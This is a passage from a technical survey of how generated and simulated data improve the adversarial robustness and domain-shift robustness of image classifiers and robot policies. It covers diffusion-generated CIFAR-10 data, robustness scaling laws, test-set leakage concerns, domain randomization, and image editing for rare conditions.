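| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 73.5% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Leaving out the real images entirely lowered this network's score by 0.2 points, which is within the variation one would expect between training runs. The generator had already been trained on those real images.

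**Training length.** An epoch is 50,000 images regardless of the pool's size, so generated images do not make it slower, but using a large pool well takes more epochs. Wang and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 from a run of 2,000 epochs, with 20% real images in each. The network trained on each real image about 400 times and on each of the 50 million generated images once or twice. They report that generated data eliminated robust overfitting.

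### When robustness carries over to real images

A network that is robust on generated images need not be robust on real ones. Sehwag and colleagues bounded the difference. They define the average robustness of a classifier h on a distribution D as the expected distance from an input to the nearest point that h gets wrong, written Rob(h, D). For a real distribution D and a generated one D̃ with the same mix of classes, they prove that for every classifier

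$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde D)$$

The right-hand side is the conditional Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance between partners when real and generated images are paired within each class. To prove the bound, suppose a real image x is paired with a generated image x′, and the nearest mistake to x′ is at distance r. Then the distance from x to that mistake is at most r plus the distance from x to x′. The same argument holds with x and x′ swapped, and averaging over all pairs gives the theorem.

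The theorem is a weaker guide to practice than it looks. The distance is hard to estimate from samples, which is why the team needed ARC. Two different pictures of a cat usually lie much further apart than any radius in use, so the bound probably allows a far larger loss of robustness than anyone observes. A small distance limits how much robustness a classifier can lose in the move to real images, but does not by itself make the generated set the best one to train on. Ouyang and colleagues' optimum, for example, is deliberately different from the real distribution.

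Gowal and colleagues identified conditions under which training on generated images is as good as training on the real distribution. For a network of limited size, it is enough that the labeller is right on every realistic image and the generated distribution matches the real one. For a network of unlimited size, the match can be much looser. The labeller must still be right, every kind of realistic image must have some chance of appearing, and the generator must never produce an image that lies within the permitted change of a realistic one but has a different label. This last condition prevents contradictory training examples, and it is easy to meet approximately because random sampling rarely produces an adversarial example.

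Under these looser conditions, even very poor images should help, and the team's experiments support this. The team fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the 5,000 training images of each class and drew 100,000 samples per class. The samples were coloured blurs with an FID of 117.62. When they made up 20% of each batch, they raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by 0.93 points, about as much as weight averaging or TRADES. Robust accuracy fell when blurs made up more than half of the batch, as expected if a network with limited capacity uses much of it on blurs. The diffusion images added 6.29 points on the same network, so most of the benefit still comes from realism.

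### Where the gain comes from

The generator was trained only on the 50,000 images that the classifier already had, so it cannot add facts about the world that those images lack. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound still applies, because it covers every procedure that turns n examples into a classifier, including one that trains a generator and then trains a classifier on its output. In the Gaussian problem, a billion generated examples would not help a trainer with too few real ones.

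Generated images can make up for a training method that uses its data badly, as adversarial training does on CIFAR-10. The network memorises its attacked training images and learns too little that applies to other images. A diffusion model trained on the same images has different assumptions built into its design and denoising task, and these evidently suit photographs. Its samples fill in the space between the training images, and there are too many of them to memorise. Sehwag and colleagues found that a small network trained on a million diffusion images and no real ones reached 53.1% robust accuracy on real test images, compared with 48.7% when trained on the 50,000 real images.

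If this account is right, the diffusion model should contain useful information that a trainer can extract without generating any images. Huang and colleagues did this by passing a slightly noisy copy of each training image through a frozen diffusion model and recording the activity in its middle layers. The classifier receives the attacked image, and a small extra network converts the classifier's internal features into the diffusion model's format. An additional loss term, with weight 1.2, rewards agreement between the converted features and the recorded activity. Without generated images, this method raised a WRN-34-10's robust accuracy at 8/255 from 55.27% to 57.71% and its clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18%. Added to training with a million generated images, it raised a WRN-28-10's robust accuracy from 63.35% to 64.09%.

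As a control, they replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images instead of denoising them. Robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, lower than without any alignment, so the benefit comes from learning to generate and not merely from seeing noise. Huang and colleagues doubt that image quality is the main reason generated data helps. They cite earlier evidence that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones, which fits Ouyang and colleagues' theory.

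Training the generator on additional real images can further improve robustness. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Wang and colleagues report that robust accuracy rose from 21.56% to 23.40% with a generator trained on TinyImageNet alone, and to 31.30% with one trained on all of ImageNet. The run with the ImageNet generator also used a smaller share of real images in each batch (20% against 40%), so the generator may not account for all of the larger gain. Even so, results that rely on a generator trained on a larger dataset belong in a different category from those on CIFAR-10.

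### Results

All the accuracies under attack in this table were measured with AutoAttack. The figure for Carmon and colleagues is lower than the 62.5% above because AutoAttack is a stronger test than the one used there.

| Source | Dataset and radius | Images added | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 500,000 real | 89.7% | 59.53% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 10 million generated | 87.0% | 60.6% |
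| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 50 million generated | 95.54% | 84.86% |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 50 million generated | 75.22% | 42.67% |

Sehwag and colleagues' 60.6% is competitive with the results from extra real data, as they claim, but they used twenty times as many images to reach it. Each photograph therefore helped more, on average, than each generated image. This matters less than it would if someone had to collect the generated images, since producing them takes only computing time.

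Networks and training lengths differ between the rows, so not all of the rise is due to better images. Results for a single network design give the clearest comparison. Gowal and colleagues' largest network, WRN-70-16, had 57.14% robust accuracy without generated images, 63.58% with a million, and 66.10% with 100 million and longer training. Its clean accuracy also rose, from 85.29% to 88.74%, whereas raising β in TRADES increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues kept almost the same training procedure and changed the diffusion model. With a million generated images, the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 rose from 60.73% to 63.96%. They credit the better generator, although they also switched to class-conditional sampling and filtering.

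Much of the progress since then has come from larger networks and more computing. Wu and colleagues trained a large vision transformer on Wang and colleagues' images and reached 74.97% on CIFAR-10, after 10,000 epochs, and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. A smaller transformer trained for 2,000 epochs reached 71.31% on CIFAR-10, close to the older design's accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% by fitting scaling laws for model size, dataset size and image quality. The strongest of these recipes that Huang and colleagues tried was the smaller transformer, which their alignment improved from 71.31% to 72.03%.

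On ImageNet, which has over a million real training images, the early gains were small. Sehwag and colleagues raised accuracy from 28.1% to 28.4% at a radius of 2/255 on reduced images, and Gowal and colleagues raised it from 44.44% to 45.30% at 4/255. Huang and colleagues got larger gains at 4/255 with four million images from a newer diffusion model. The generated data raised one network from 49.40% to 54.34% and another from 51.62% to 54.88%, and aligning features raised them further, to 56.42% and 55.53%. Both networks were pretrained on a large outside collection of images, so these results don't come from ImageNet alone.

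In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure of 71.54% under AutoAttack on ImageNet, after scaling up both the network and the generated data. They had to control oscillations in the training loss that led to overfitting. Their abstract gives no radius, and the figure is comparable with Huang and colleagues' only if it refers to 4/255, RobustBench's standard for ImageNet. It is close to the 71.0% under an ℓ∞ attack that *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports for a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. If the radii match, generated images have served as a substitute for a web-scale collection.

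### Do generated images give away the test?

Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that these scores are inflated because a pool of millions of generated images will contain some that closely resemble test images, so the network in effect trains on near-duplicates of them. They report that generated sets are more similar to the test set than the original training set is, and that the gains are largest on the test images with the closest generated matches. Training on only the most similar 1% or so of the generated images can give about the same robustness as training on all of them.

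The similarity is weaker evidence that the generator absorbed the test set than it seems. The closest of 50 million draws from a distribution will be nearer to any given image than the closest of 50,000, even if the draws are independent of that image. The same number of real photographs would show the same effect. A generator that had absorbed the test set would produce images closer to test images than to training images. Gowal and colleagues used the features of the Inception network to find the real or generated image nearest to each of 10,000 diffusion samples. It was a training image for 29.29% of them and a test image for 29.17%. Fair sampling from the underlying distribution should produce nearly equal shares like these, which also count against the generator merely copying its training images.

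The 1% experiment is harder to dismiss, but picking out the 1% requires looking at the test images. A trainer can't legitimately do that, and has to generate the other 99% too because any of those images might be close to a future input. The experiment does suggest that the gain is local, meaning that the network becomes robust around images that closely resemble ones it has seen. If so, the generated images should help about as much on new images from the same source as CIFAR-10 as they do on the test set. They may help much less on images from a different source, and a benchmark score would not reveal this.

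Testing on fresh images would settle the matter, and a similar test of language models confirmed the suspicion. *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* finds that training on synthetic data written to resemble a benchmark can inflate scores just as much as training on the benchmark's test questions. The test used a rewritten version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that kept the structure of each solution but changed the story. Models that had trained on problems resembling the originals did substantially worse on the rewritten ones. The result does not carry over directly to CIFAR-10, because the image generators learned only from training images, whereas the synthetic mathematics problems were written to resemble the benchmark.

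## How much robustness more generated data can buy

Gowal and colleagues' largest network gained far more robustness from its first million generated images than from the next 99 million. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how the gain from adding images shrinks as their number grows, and whether robustness levels off before 100%. They trained more than 230 networks on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from network size and the number and quality of training images.

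The networks were WideResNets (WRN above) in eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights. The images came from three generators run at seven settings, with FID scores from 35.54 down to 1.65. Four settings supplied up to 100 million images each, and the other three up to 30 million. Training followed Wang and colleagues' recipe without the real images. Each network saw almost every image only once, so a larger dataset meant new images rather than repeats.

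### The scaling law

With N for the number of weights and D for the number of images, the fitted law is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

L is the TRADES loss on the test set. The term with N is the loss from having too small a network, and the term with D is the loss from having too few images. Doubling N or D reduces its own term by about 15% and doesn't change the other. The last term is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images. Lower image quality (a higher FID) raises this last term and shrinks the term with D, so extra images reduce the loss less.

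The team fitted the constants for network and dataset size to 40 runs on the best images, then fitted the two exponents for quality to runs at three other settings. The law predicted the losses well at two held-out settings. It fits the worst images (FID 35.54) poorly, so the team also built a more complicated formula in which poor images cause overfitting sooner. This formula covers all seven settings and leads to similar conclusions.

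To turn losses into accuracies, they fitted a straight line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496·L. The accuracy is under forty steps of PGD, which usually gives about a point more than AutoAttack. For a network with 267 million weights, the size of Wang and colleagues' best, and images with an FID of 1.65, the published constants give:

| Generated images | Loss from too few images | Predicted accuracy under PGD |
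|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.185 | 65% |
| 100 million | 0.109 | 71% |
| 1 billion | 0.064 | 74% |
| 10 billion | 0.038 | 76% |
| unlimited | 0 | 79% |

The first tenfold increase adds about 6 points, the second 3 and the third 2. All rows below the second are extrapolated, and the constants are rounded, so the predictions could easily be off by about a point.

### Dividing a compute budget

A training run takes about 7,822·N·D arithmetic operations, where N is the size of the network and D is the number of images it trains on, so on a fixed budget a larger network has to train on fewer images. To minimise the loss as the compute budget grows, network size and the number of images should increase at nearly the same rate. With 100 times the compute, the network should be about 9 times as large and train on about 11 times as many images. When the images are poor, more of the budget should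 go into the network.

By this standard, Wang and colleagues' network was too large for its compute budget. Under the law, the best size for that budget is about 79 million weights instead of 267 million, and the same compute can then process more than three times as many training images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained this smaller network, and it reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger one.

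A network smaller than the recommended size can also be worth training, because it takes less compute each time someone uses it. Training a network half the recommended size to the same predicted loss takes only about 10% more compute. It needs slightly more than twice as many images, but each image takes half as much compute to process.

### The record and its rivals

In their largest run, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 366 million weights on 500 million images, drawn from a pool of 300 million generated ones with one real image mixed in for every seven. It reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. Another of their networks, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7% under AutoAttack, also above the previous record. Clean accuracy still lags behind the 99.5% listed in *VanillaBench* for the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier.

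Brau and colleagues (2026) still call this the state of the art in empirical robustness, and RobustBench ranks it first, although another entry on the leaderboard has a higher AutoAttack score. That entry uses *MeanSparse* (2024), an operation that can be added to a trained network to suppress small variations of its internal values around their averages. Adding it to Bartoldson and colleagues' network raised the AutoAttack score to 75.28%, and *VanillaBench* lists the result as the most robust model. But suppressing small variations also removes the gradients that an attack follows. When the attack used a workable approximation on the backward pass, as Athalye and colleagues had done against thermometer encoding, accuracy fell to 73.10%, lower than the AutoAttack score without the add-on. The same thing happened on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, where the score fell from 44.78% to 42.25%.

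Wu and colleagues' vision transformer is a more serious rival because it reaches 74.97%, above 73.71%, although the leaderboard does not include it. Its 10,000 epochs also amount to 500 million training images, drawn from a pool of only 50 million. The constants in the scaling law describe WideResNets, and a different design can evidently get more out of the same number of images. Bartoldson and colleagues call for testing the law on transformers and other datasets.

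### The plateau near 90%

If N and D are unlimited and FID is zero, only the floor of 0.48 remains, which the straight line converts to 90% accuracy. With images as good as the best in the study, the floor is 0.56 and the accuracy limit is about 84%. The more complicated formula has a floor of 0.52 at zero FID, which the same line converts to 87%.

These limits are far from anything the team observed. Their best network is at 74%, and no generator came close to an FID of zero, so "near 90%" is best read as a rough figure.

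The compute estimate depends on the same extrapolation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. That is 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading GPUs of 2024, and hundreds of millions of times the compute of their record run. The estimate assumes that nobody improves the training method or the network design, and they conclude that progress has to come from such improvements.

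Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found even lower returns. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, and the best AutoAttack accuracy grew as compute to the power 0.01. Ten times the compute would therefore raise an accuracy of 60% to about 61.4%. Bartoldson and colleagues' law predicts a gain of about 3 points from ten times the compute that Wang and colleagues used. A likely reason for the difference is that Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than a million generated images, so their extra compute went into larger networks, more attack steps and longer training. Whether a run used generated images at all was one of the best predictors of its robustness, along with the loss function and network size.

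There is less evidence from other kinds of data. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered test pictures with masks, inserted objects, changes of style and ordinary corruption such as noise, without limiting the size of the change or using the models' gradients. They then measured the share of correct answers that these changes spoiled. This share was 3.2 percentage points lower with ten times as much training data, and 13.4 points lower with a model ten times larger. The larger models also tended to have more data, so these two simple fits do not separate the effects. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected collection, and models with about 155 times as much data nearly matched it. The study provides little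 evidence about worst-case changes within a radius, but its results are consistent with the CIFAR-10 findings that returns diminish and that quality matters. Certified accuracy also grows only logarithmically with the amount of data.

### Images that no longer show their label

A limit below 100% could be an artefact of the formula, or it could mean that some attacked images have no right answer. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions, marking their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, also labelled the attacked versions.

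The three people labeled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly on average, and each scored at least 21 points lower on them than on the originals. If people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 labeled 44% of the 2,629 correctly, which gives it 85.31% under the same assumption.

The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had made the image look like something else, such as a bird or a deer. The rest didn't clearly show any class. Attacks during training can also make an image look like another class. For example, one picture of a horse looked partly like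 a dog after the usual ten steps of PGD, but the network was still trained to label it a horse.

Invalid images violate the threat model's assumption that permitted changes don't alter what an image shows. The benchmark still scores them against the original label, so a classifier that labels them as people do is marked wrong. A score of 100% would therefore be the wrong target. Excluding invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. The network is closer to human performance than its benchmark score suggests, but a 17-point gap remains, so invalid images account for only part of its failures.

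The 90% is a rough estimate, partly because it comes from only three colleagues, who knew that they were looking at attacked images. The 2,629 images are harder than average because they include the 632 or so that the network gets wrong even without an attack. People also misread more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. But the estimate could also be too high, because nobody checked the 7,371 images that people are assumed to get right, and an attack aimed at people rather than the network might fool them more often. The match between 90.46% and the predicted plateau therefore supports either number less than it seems to.

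There is better evidence that small changes can alter what people see. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used adversarially trained networks to find small changes that strongly shift the category people report, often to a chosen target. Changes found with ordinary networks did not have this effect. The problem therefore grows as networks become more robust, because the only changes that still fool them are ones that alter the content. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports that a lecture audience took an attacked house for a road and an attacked sea for a mountain, both within 8/255, but the test was informal and used only two pictures and a short list of answers. The defence Fort attacked is also much weaker than first reported. *Evaluating the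 Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) cut its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 62% to 11%.

A smaller radius would not fully solve the problem, because *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) finds no consistent ℓ2 length at which an altered CIFAR-10 picture becomes ambiguous to a person. Bartoldson and colleagues want attacks that can produce only valid images, and until those exist they suggest having people remove the invalid ones. But the attack produces different images for each network, so a list of invalid images made for one network may not work for another.

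Robust networks also still fail in places where people don't. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 pictures, on each of which a pair of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two answers was right. The four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with people about half the time, but this follows from the design, because people could side with only one of each pair. The results for 17 other robust networks, which weren't used to make the pictures, are more informative. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

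## Simulated and generated data for changed conditions

The attacker in the previous sections could change each colour value only up to a stated limit. Fog, nightfall, a new camera or another hospital's way of preparing tissue slides changes an image by far more than 8/255, and there is no agreed limit for such changes. An attack therefore has no defined set of changes to search, so anyone training a model to handle these conditions has to find or make examples of them.

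Testers also have to measure success differently. They collect real data from the new conditions, keep them out of training and count the model's errors on them. The result is an average over that collection and does not guarantee anything about the worst case.

The test data should be real because generated data can make a model look better than it is. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, tested one classifier on real photographs of objects in bad weather and on generated pictures of the same kinds of object in snow, rain and fog. Its accuracy was higher on the generated pictures, however strong the generated weather. They suspect that the real photographs also differ in size, quality and noise. Such differences also occur when a camera is in use, which is a reason to test on real photographs. Automatic filtering can inflate measured accuracy further by removing hard pictures.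 One common filter, which should discard only pictures that no longer show their class, also discarded 36% of the valid ones, and these tended to be hard.

A standard bound helps to sort out what can go wrong. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a survey of 232 works, give it for a classifier h that chooses between two labels:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(\mathcal{D}_S,\mathcal{D}_T) + \lambda^{*}$$

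Here ε_S is the error rate under the training conditions and ε_T is the error rate under the new ones. The distance d compares how often pairs of classifiers disagree on the two kinds of data, and λ* is the lowest combined error that any single classifier can reach on both. Trainers add simulated or generated data to reduce d. If no single classifier does well on both kinds of data, λ* stays large however similar the pictures look. Measuring λ* requires labelled data from the new conditions. The bound's assumptions also fail for a robot, because its mistakes change what it sees next. He and Xu use the bound only as an aid to diagnosis.

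### Domain randomization

A simulator provides unlimited practice but is always inaccurate in some way, such as in the light, the friction of a surface or the delay before a robot's motor responds. Domain randomization varies these settings widely enough that real conditions should fall within their range.

1. Build a simulation of the task and list the settings that may differ from reality: textures, lighting, camera position, mass, friction.
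2. Choose a range for each setting.
3. At the start of every practice episode, draw each setting at random from its range, and train the policy (the program that chooses the robot's actions) on the result.
4. Run the policy on the real robot without further training, and count the successes.

With ξ for the settings, p for the distribution they come from and J(θ, ξ) for how well a policy with weights θ performs, training looks for

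$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big]$$

The real world corresponds to another value of ξ, which nobody knows exactly. If the table changes colour in every episode, the policy cannot learn to find objects by their contrast with brown wood and has to use something that stays constant, such as their shape.

Tobin and colleagues introduced visual domain randomization in 2017. They trained a detector only on simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them. Peng and colleagues (2018) extended the idea from appearance to physics by varying mass, friction, damping and delay. In 2019 OpenAI used domain randomization to train a robot hand to manipulate a real Rubik's Cube, with a program that widened the ranges of the simulation's parameters as the policy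 improved.

The method fails when no setting of the simulator reproduces reality. He and Xu describe work from 2018 in which randomizing the physics was not enough to get a four-legged robot to walk outside the simulator. Its developers first had to improve their model of the motors, and then randomized only what they were still unsure of. Varying the numbers in a motor's equations doesn't account for effects the equations leave out. Cloth is even harder to model, because its stiffness and stretch are invisible and hard to measure. In another 2018 experiment, policies trained in randomized simulations succeeded on a real robot about 90% of the time at the easiest cloth task, but only 40% of the time at diagonal folding and 47% at hanging. He and Xu conclude that more randomization does the least to close this gap.

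The objective above is an average, so a policy can score well while failing in rare settings. Rajeswaran and colleagues (2017) trained the policy on the settings where it was currently performing worst, and Pinto and colleagues (2017) trained an adversary to push the robot off balance. Both methods resemble adversarial training, but they vary friction or force instead of pixels. They also have a similar drawback, since a policy trained for the worst conditions moves more cautiously than it needs to in mild ones.

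Several experiments from 2026 tested which settings are worth varying. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares background, lighting, clutter on the table, table height and camera position. Of these, varying camera position and table height raised real-world success most, but varying everything at once worked best. Changing the background or camera position in every frame, instead of once per episode, added a further 3 to 8%.

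*AffordSim* (2026) tests how much an object's position should vary in simulated training. Five policies trained in simulation had to put a real banana on a plate, with the banana's starting position varying within a 10 cm window. The strongest policy succeeded once in ten tries when trained with no variation in position, three times with a 10 cm training window, four times with 15 cm, five times with 20 cm and four times with 30 cm. Training on more variation than the robot will meet seems to help up to a point. But the wider windows also had more data, because the number of training demonstrations grew with the window's area, from 300 at 10 cm to 2,700 at 30 cm. And with only ten tries, five successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

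Catching a moving object leaves less room for error. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, argue that training with one random setting per episode exposes a policy to too little of the variation in an action's outcomes. Their method simulates about ten variants at once so that the policy learns actions that work in many of them. They report that the policy catches objects reliably on a real robot without any real training data.

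Training in simulation still falls short of training on real data where both are available. He and Xu cite a 2025 system that reconstructs real scenes inside the simulator. Its policies succeeded 86.25% of the time on the real robot, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data. Success can be far lower when the training data is entirely synthetic. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports an average success rate of 35% over ten trials per task, after training on about 800 simulated demonstrations for each task. That was still better than the team's reference policies, which were trained on real demonstrations.

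The evidence in robotics is thinner than in the image benchmarks. He and Xu graded 185 claims about all kinds of transfer, including transfer from simulation. In 145 of them, the experiment isolated what was transferred, but only 15 of those also reported how much the results varied. He and Xu found no independent replication.

### Changing the conditions in real images

A trainer can alter only the conditions in real photographs instead of simulating entire scenes. The vehicles, roads and people stay real, and their labels usually remain valid. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to camouflaged military vehicles.

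1. They collected 360 photographs of 15 kinds of vehicle without camouflage.
2. They wrote instructions such as adding branches or netting, and a diffusion model edited the photographs accordingly while keeping the vehicle and scene. This gave 1,080 edited images.
3. Each edited image kept the label of its original. A detection program drew new boxes around the vehicles, and people corrected its mistakes.
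4. They mixed edited and original images, repeating the originals until the edited images made up the desired share, and trained a detector for about the same number of steps at every share.
5. They tested it on 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles.

The measure is mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 for finding each object, outlining it and naming it correctly. Without edited images, the detector scored 86.6 on ordinary vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. The team compared two editing models, Qwen and Flux, with a crude control that laid black bars across the photographs. These are the scores on real camouflaged vehicles:

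| Share of altered images | Qwen | Flux | Black bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.8 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| 25% | 69.9 | 61.4 | 62.6 |
| 50% | 61.5 | 55.5 | 62.8 |
| 75% | 63.8 | 48.6 | 57.8 |
| 100% | 54.9 | 30.0 | 54.7 |

Training data with 25% Qwen images gave the best result, recovering 13 of the 30 points lost to camouflage without lowering the score on ordinary vehicles. Black bars alone recovered nearly 6 points, so almost half of the gain may come from training on partly hidden vehicles. Flux images did no better than the bars. Scores generally fell once altered images made up more than 25 to 50% of the data, but differences of a few points mean little with three training runs per setting.

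This differs from the CIFAR-10 results, where a network trained only on generated images was about as robust as one also trained on real images. The generator there was trained on CIFAR-10, whereas Qwen and Flux are general-purpose models. Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, compared both kinds of generator on CIFAR-10. Classifiers trained on images from EDM, the design that Wang and colleagues used, performed much like classifiers trained on real images. Those trained on images from Stable Diffusion, a general text-to-image model, did much worse on real photographs, and closing the gap required a training set with 30 to 40% real images.

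Crashes are more common at night and in bad weather, but most labelled driving footage shows clear days, so researchers edit clear images to show other conditions. A model that learns to turn sunshine into fog ideally needs pairs of images showing the same scene in both, which are hard to photograph. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) describes creating such pairs in CARLA, a driving simulator, by recording a drive in clear weather and replaying it in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The researchers used these pairs to help train a model that converts real clear photographs. They also trained a network to label every pixel in an image, using clear and converted photographs but no real bad-weather ones. On real bad-weather images, the average overlap between its predicted regions and the true ones for each class was 78.57%. The same network scored lower when trained without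 the converted images.

*FrozenDrive* (2026) similarly converts ordinary scenes into night and rain, and tests a driving system on real footage of both conditions. At night, the system detected objects and mapped the road better than with any rival method, and its planned routes had smaller errors. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025), which presents video generators from the chip company NVIDIA, also reports the largest gains in difficult scenes, and some gain even when the generated data is added to a large real dataset.

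Edited images can be useful for training even when the edits are implausible. In *Does Feasibility Matter?*, Liu, Bader and Kim (2025) changed the background, colour or texture of objects in real photographs, using both plausible edits and implausible ones, such as a terrier on an oil rig. Across three datasets, one each of pets, aircraft and cars, training on real images alone gave an average accuracy of 90.8%. Adding images with new backgrounds raised it to 92.4% if the backgrounds were plausible and 92.5% if they were not. New colours and textures made almost no difference, probably because they altered features that identify the object.

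Those three test sets contained ordinary photographs, so they were a poor test of changed conditions. The same team also used Waterbirds, a collection that pairs land birds and water birds with backgrounds of land or water. A network can learn to recognise the water instead of the bird, and then it misclassifies a duck shown in a wood. Adding plausible backgrounds to the real data improved accuracy by 7.2 points, and adding implausible ones improved it by 8.8. The implausible backgrounds may have helped more because they broke the link between bird and habitat.

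Changes of style raise the question of how far an image should move from the original. Dünkel and colleagues made this adjustable by training small additions to the weights of a diffusion model, one for each of 100 ImageNet classes and each of 14 changes, including snow, fog, cartoon and tattoo. The generator then uses the weights

$$\theta^{*} = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{change}}$$

where s sets the strength. At s = 0 the picture is ordinary, and raising s makes the snow heavier or the cartoon style more pronounced. The additions are inactive during the first quarter of the denoising steps, which fix the layout of the picture, so mainly the appearance changes.

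Dünkel and colleagues built these images for testing, but also used them to fine-tune a classifier, or train an existing network a little further. Half of the fine-tuning images were generated and half came from ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 27.34% to 37.57% on ImageNet-R, a set of real cartoons, paintings, sculptures and similar renditions of ImageNet classes, but fell from 80.15% to 78.11% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They did not fine-tune a second copy on real images alone, so the extra training may account for part of the gain or the loss. Eight of their 14 changes also came from ImageNet-R's own list of styles, so the result shows only that generated cartoons and paintings can prepare a network for real ones.

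### Filling in rare groups

Sometimes every condition is familiar and only a combination is missing. Average accuracy can hide this, because a rare group hardly affects it. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy within whichever group the model does worst on:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\; \Pr\big(h(x)=y \mid (x,y)\in g\big)$$

*Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) studied a simple case, classifying photographs of celebrities by whether the person is blond. The training data contained blond men and dark-haired people of both sexes, but no blonde women. An ordinary classifier was right 87.0% of the time overall but only 4.0% of the time in its worst group, evidently because it had learned to classify women as not blonde.

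A diffusion model trained on the same photographs could not reliably supply images of blonde women, because it had learned the same false rule. Some of the women it generated had beards. It scored 41.3 out of 100 for whether its images had the requested attributes, compared with 96.6 for a generator trained on all four combinations.

CoInD, the team's method, makes the generator treat hair colour and sex as independent. A diffusion model in effect learns the gradient of log p(x), the direction in which to change a noisy image to make it more likely. If the two attributes are independent, the direction for "blond and female" should equal the direction for "blond" plus the direction for "female", minus the direction for a face in general. CoInD adds a penalty for departures from this rule:

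$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CI}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x\log p(x\mid c_1,c_2) - \nabla_x\log p(x\mid c_1) - \nabla_x\log p(x\mid c_2) + \nabla_x\log p(x)\big\|^2$$

The generator can then learn what blond hair looks like from the men and combine it with the faces of dark-haired women. The generator's attribute score rose to 85.4. The team generated 20,000 images, split evenly among the four combinations, trained a new classifier on only these images and tested it on real photographs.

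| Training data | Method | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | ordinary training | 87.0% | 4.0% |
| Real | group-robust training (G-DRO) | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Real | compositional risk minimization (CRM) | 93.0% | 73.3% |
| Generated | ordinary diffusion model | 90.0% | 55.8% |
| Generated | CoInD | 84.1% | 80.7% |

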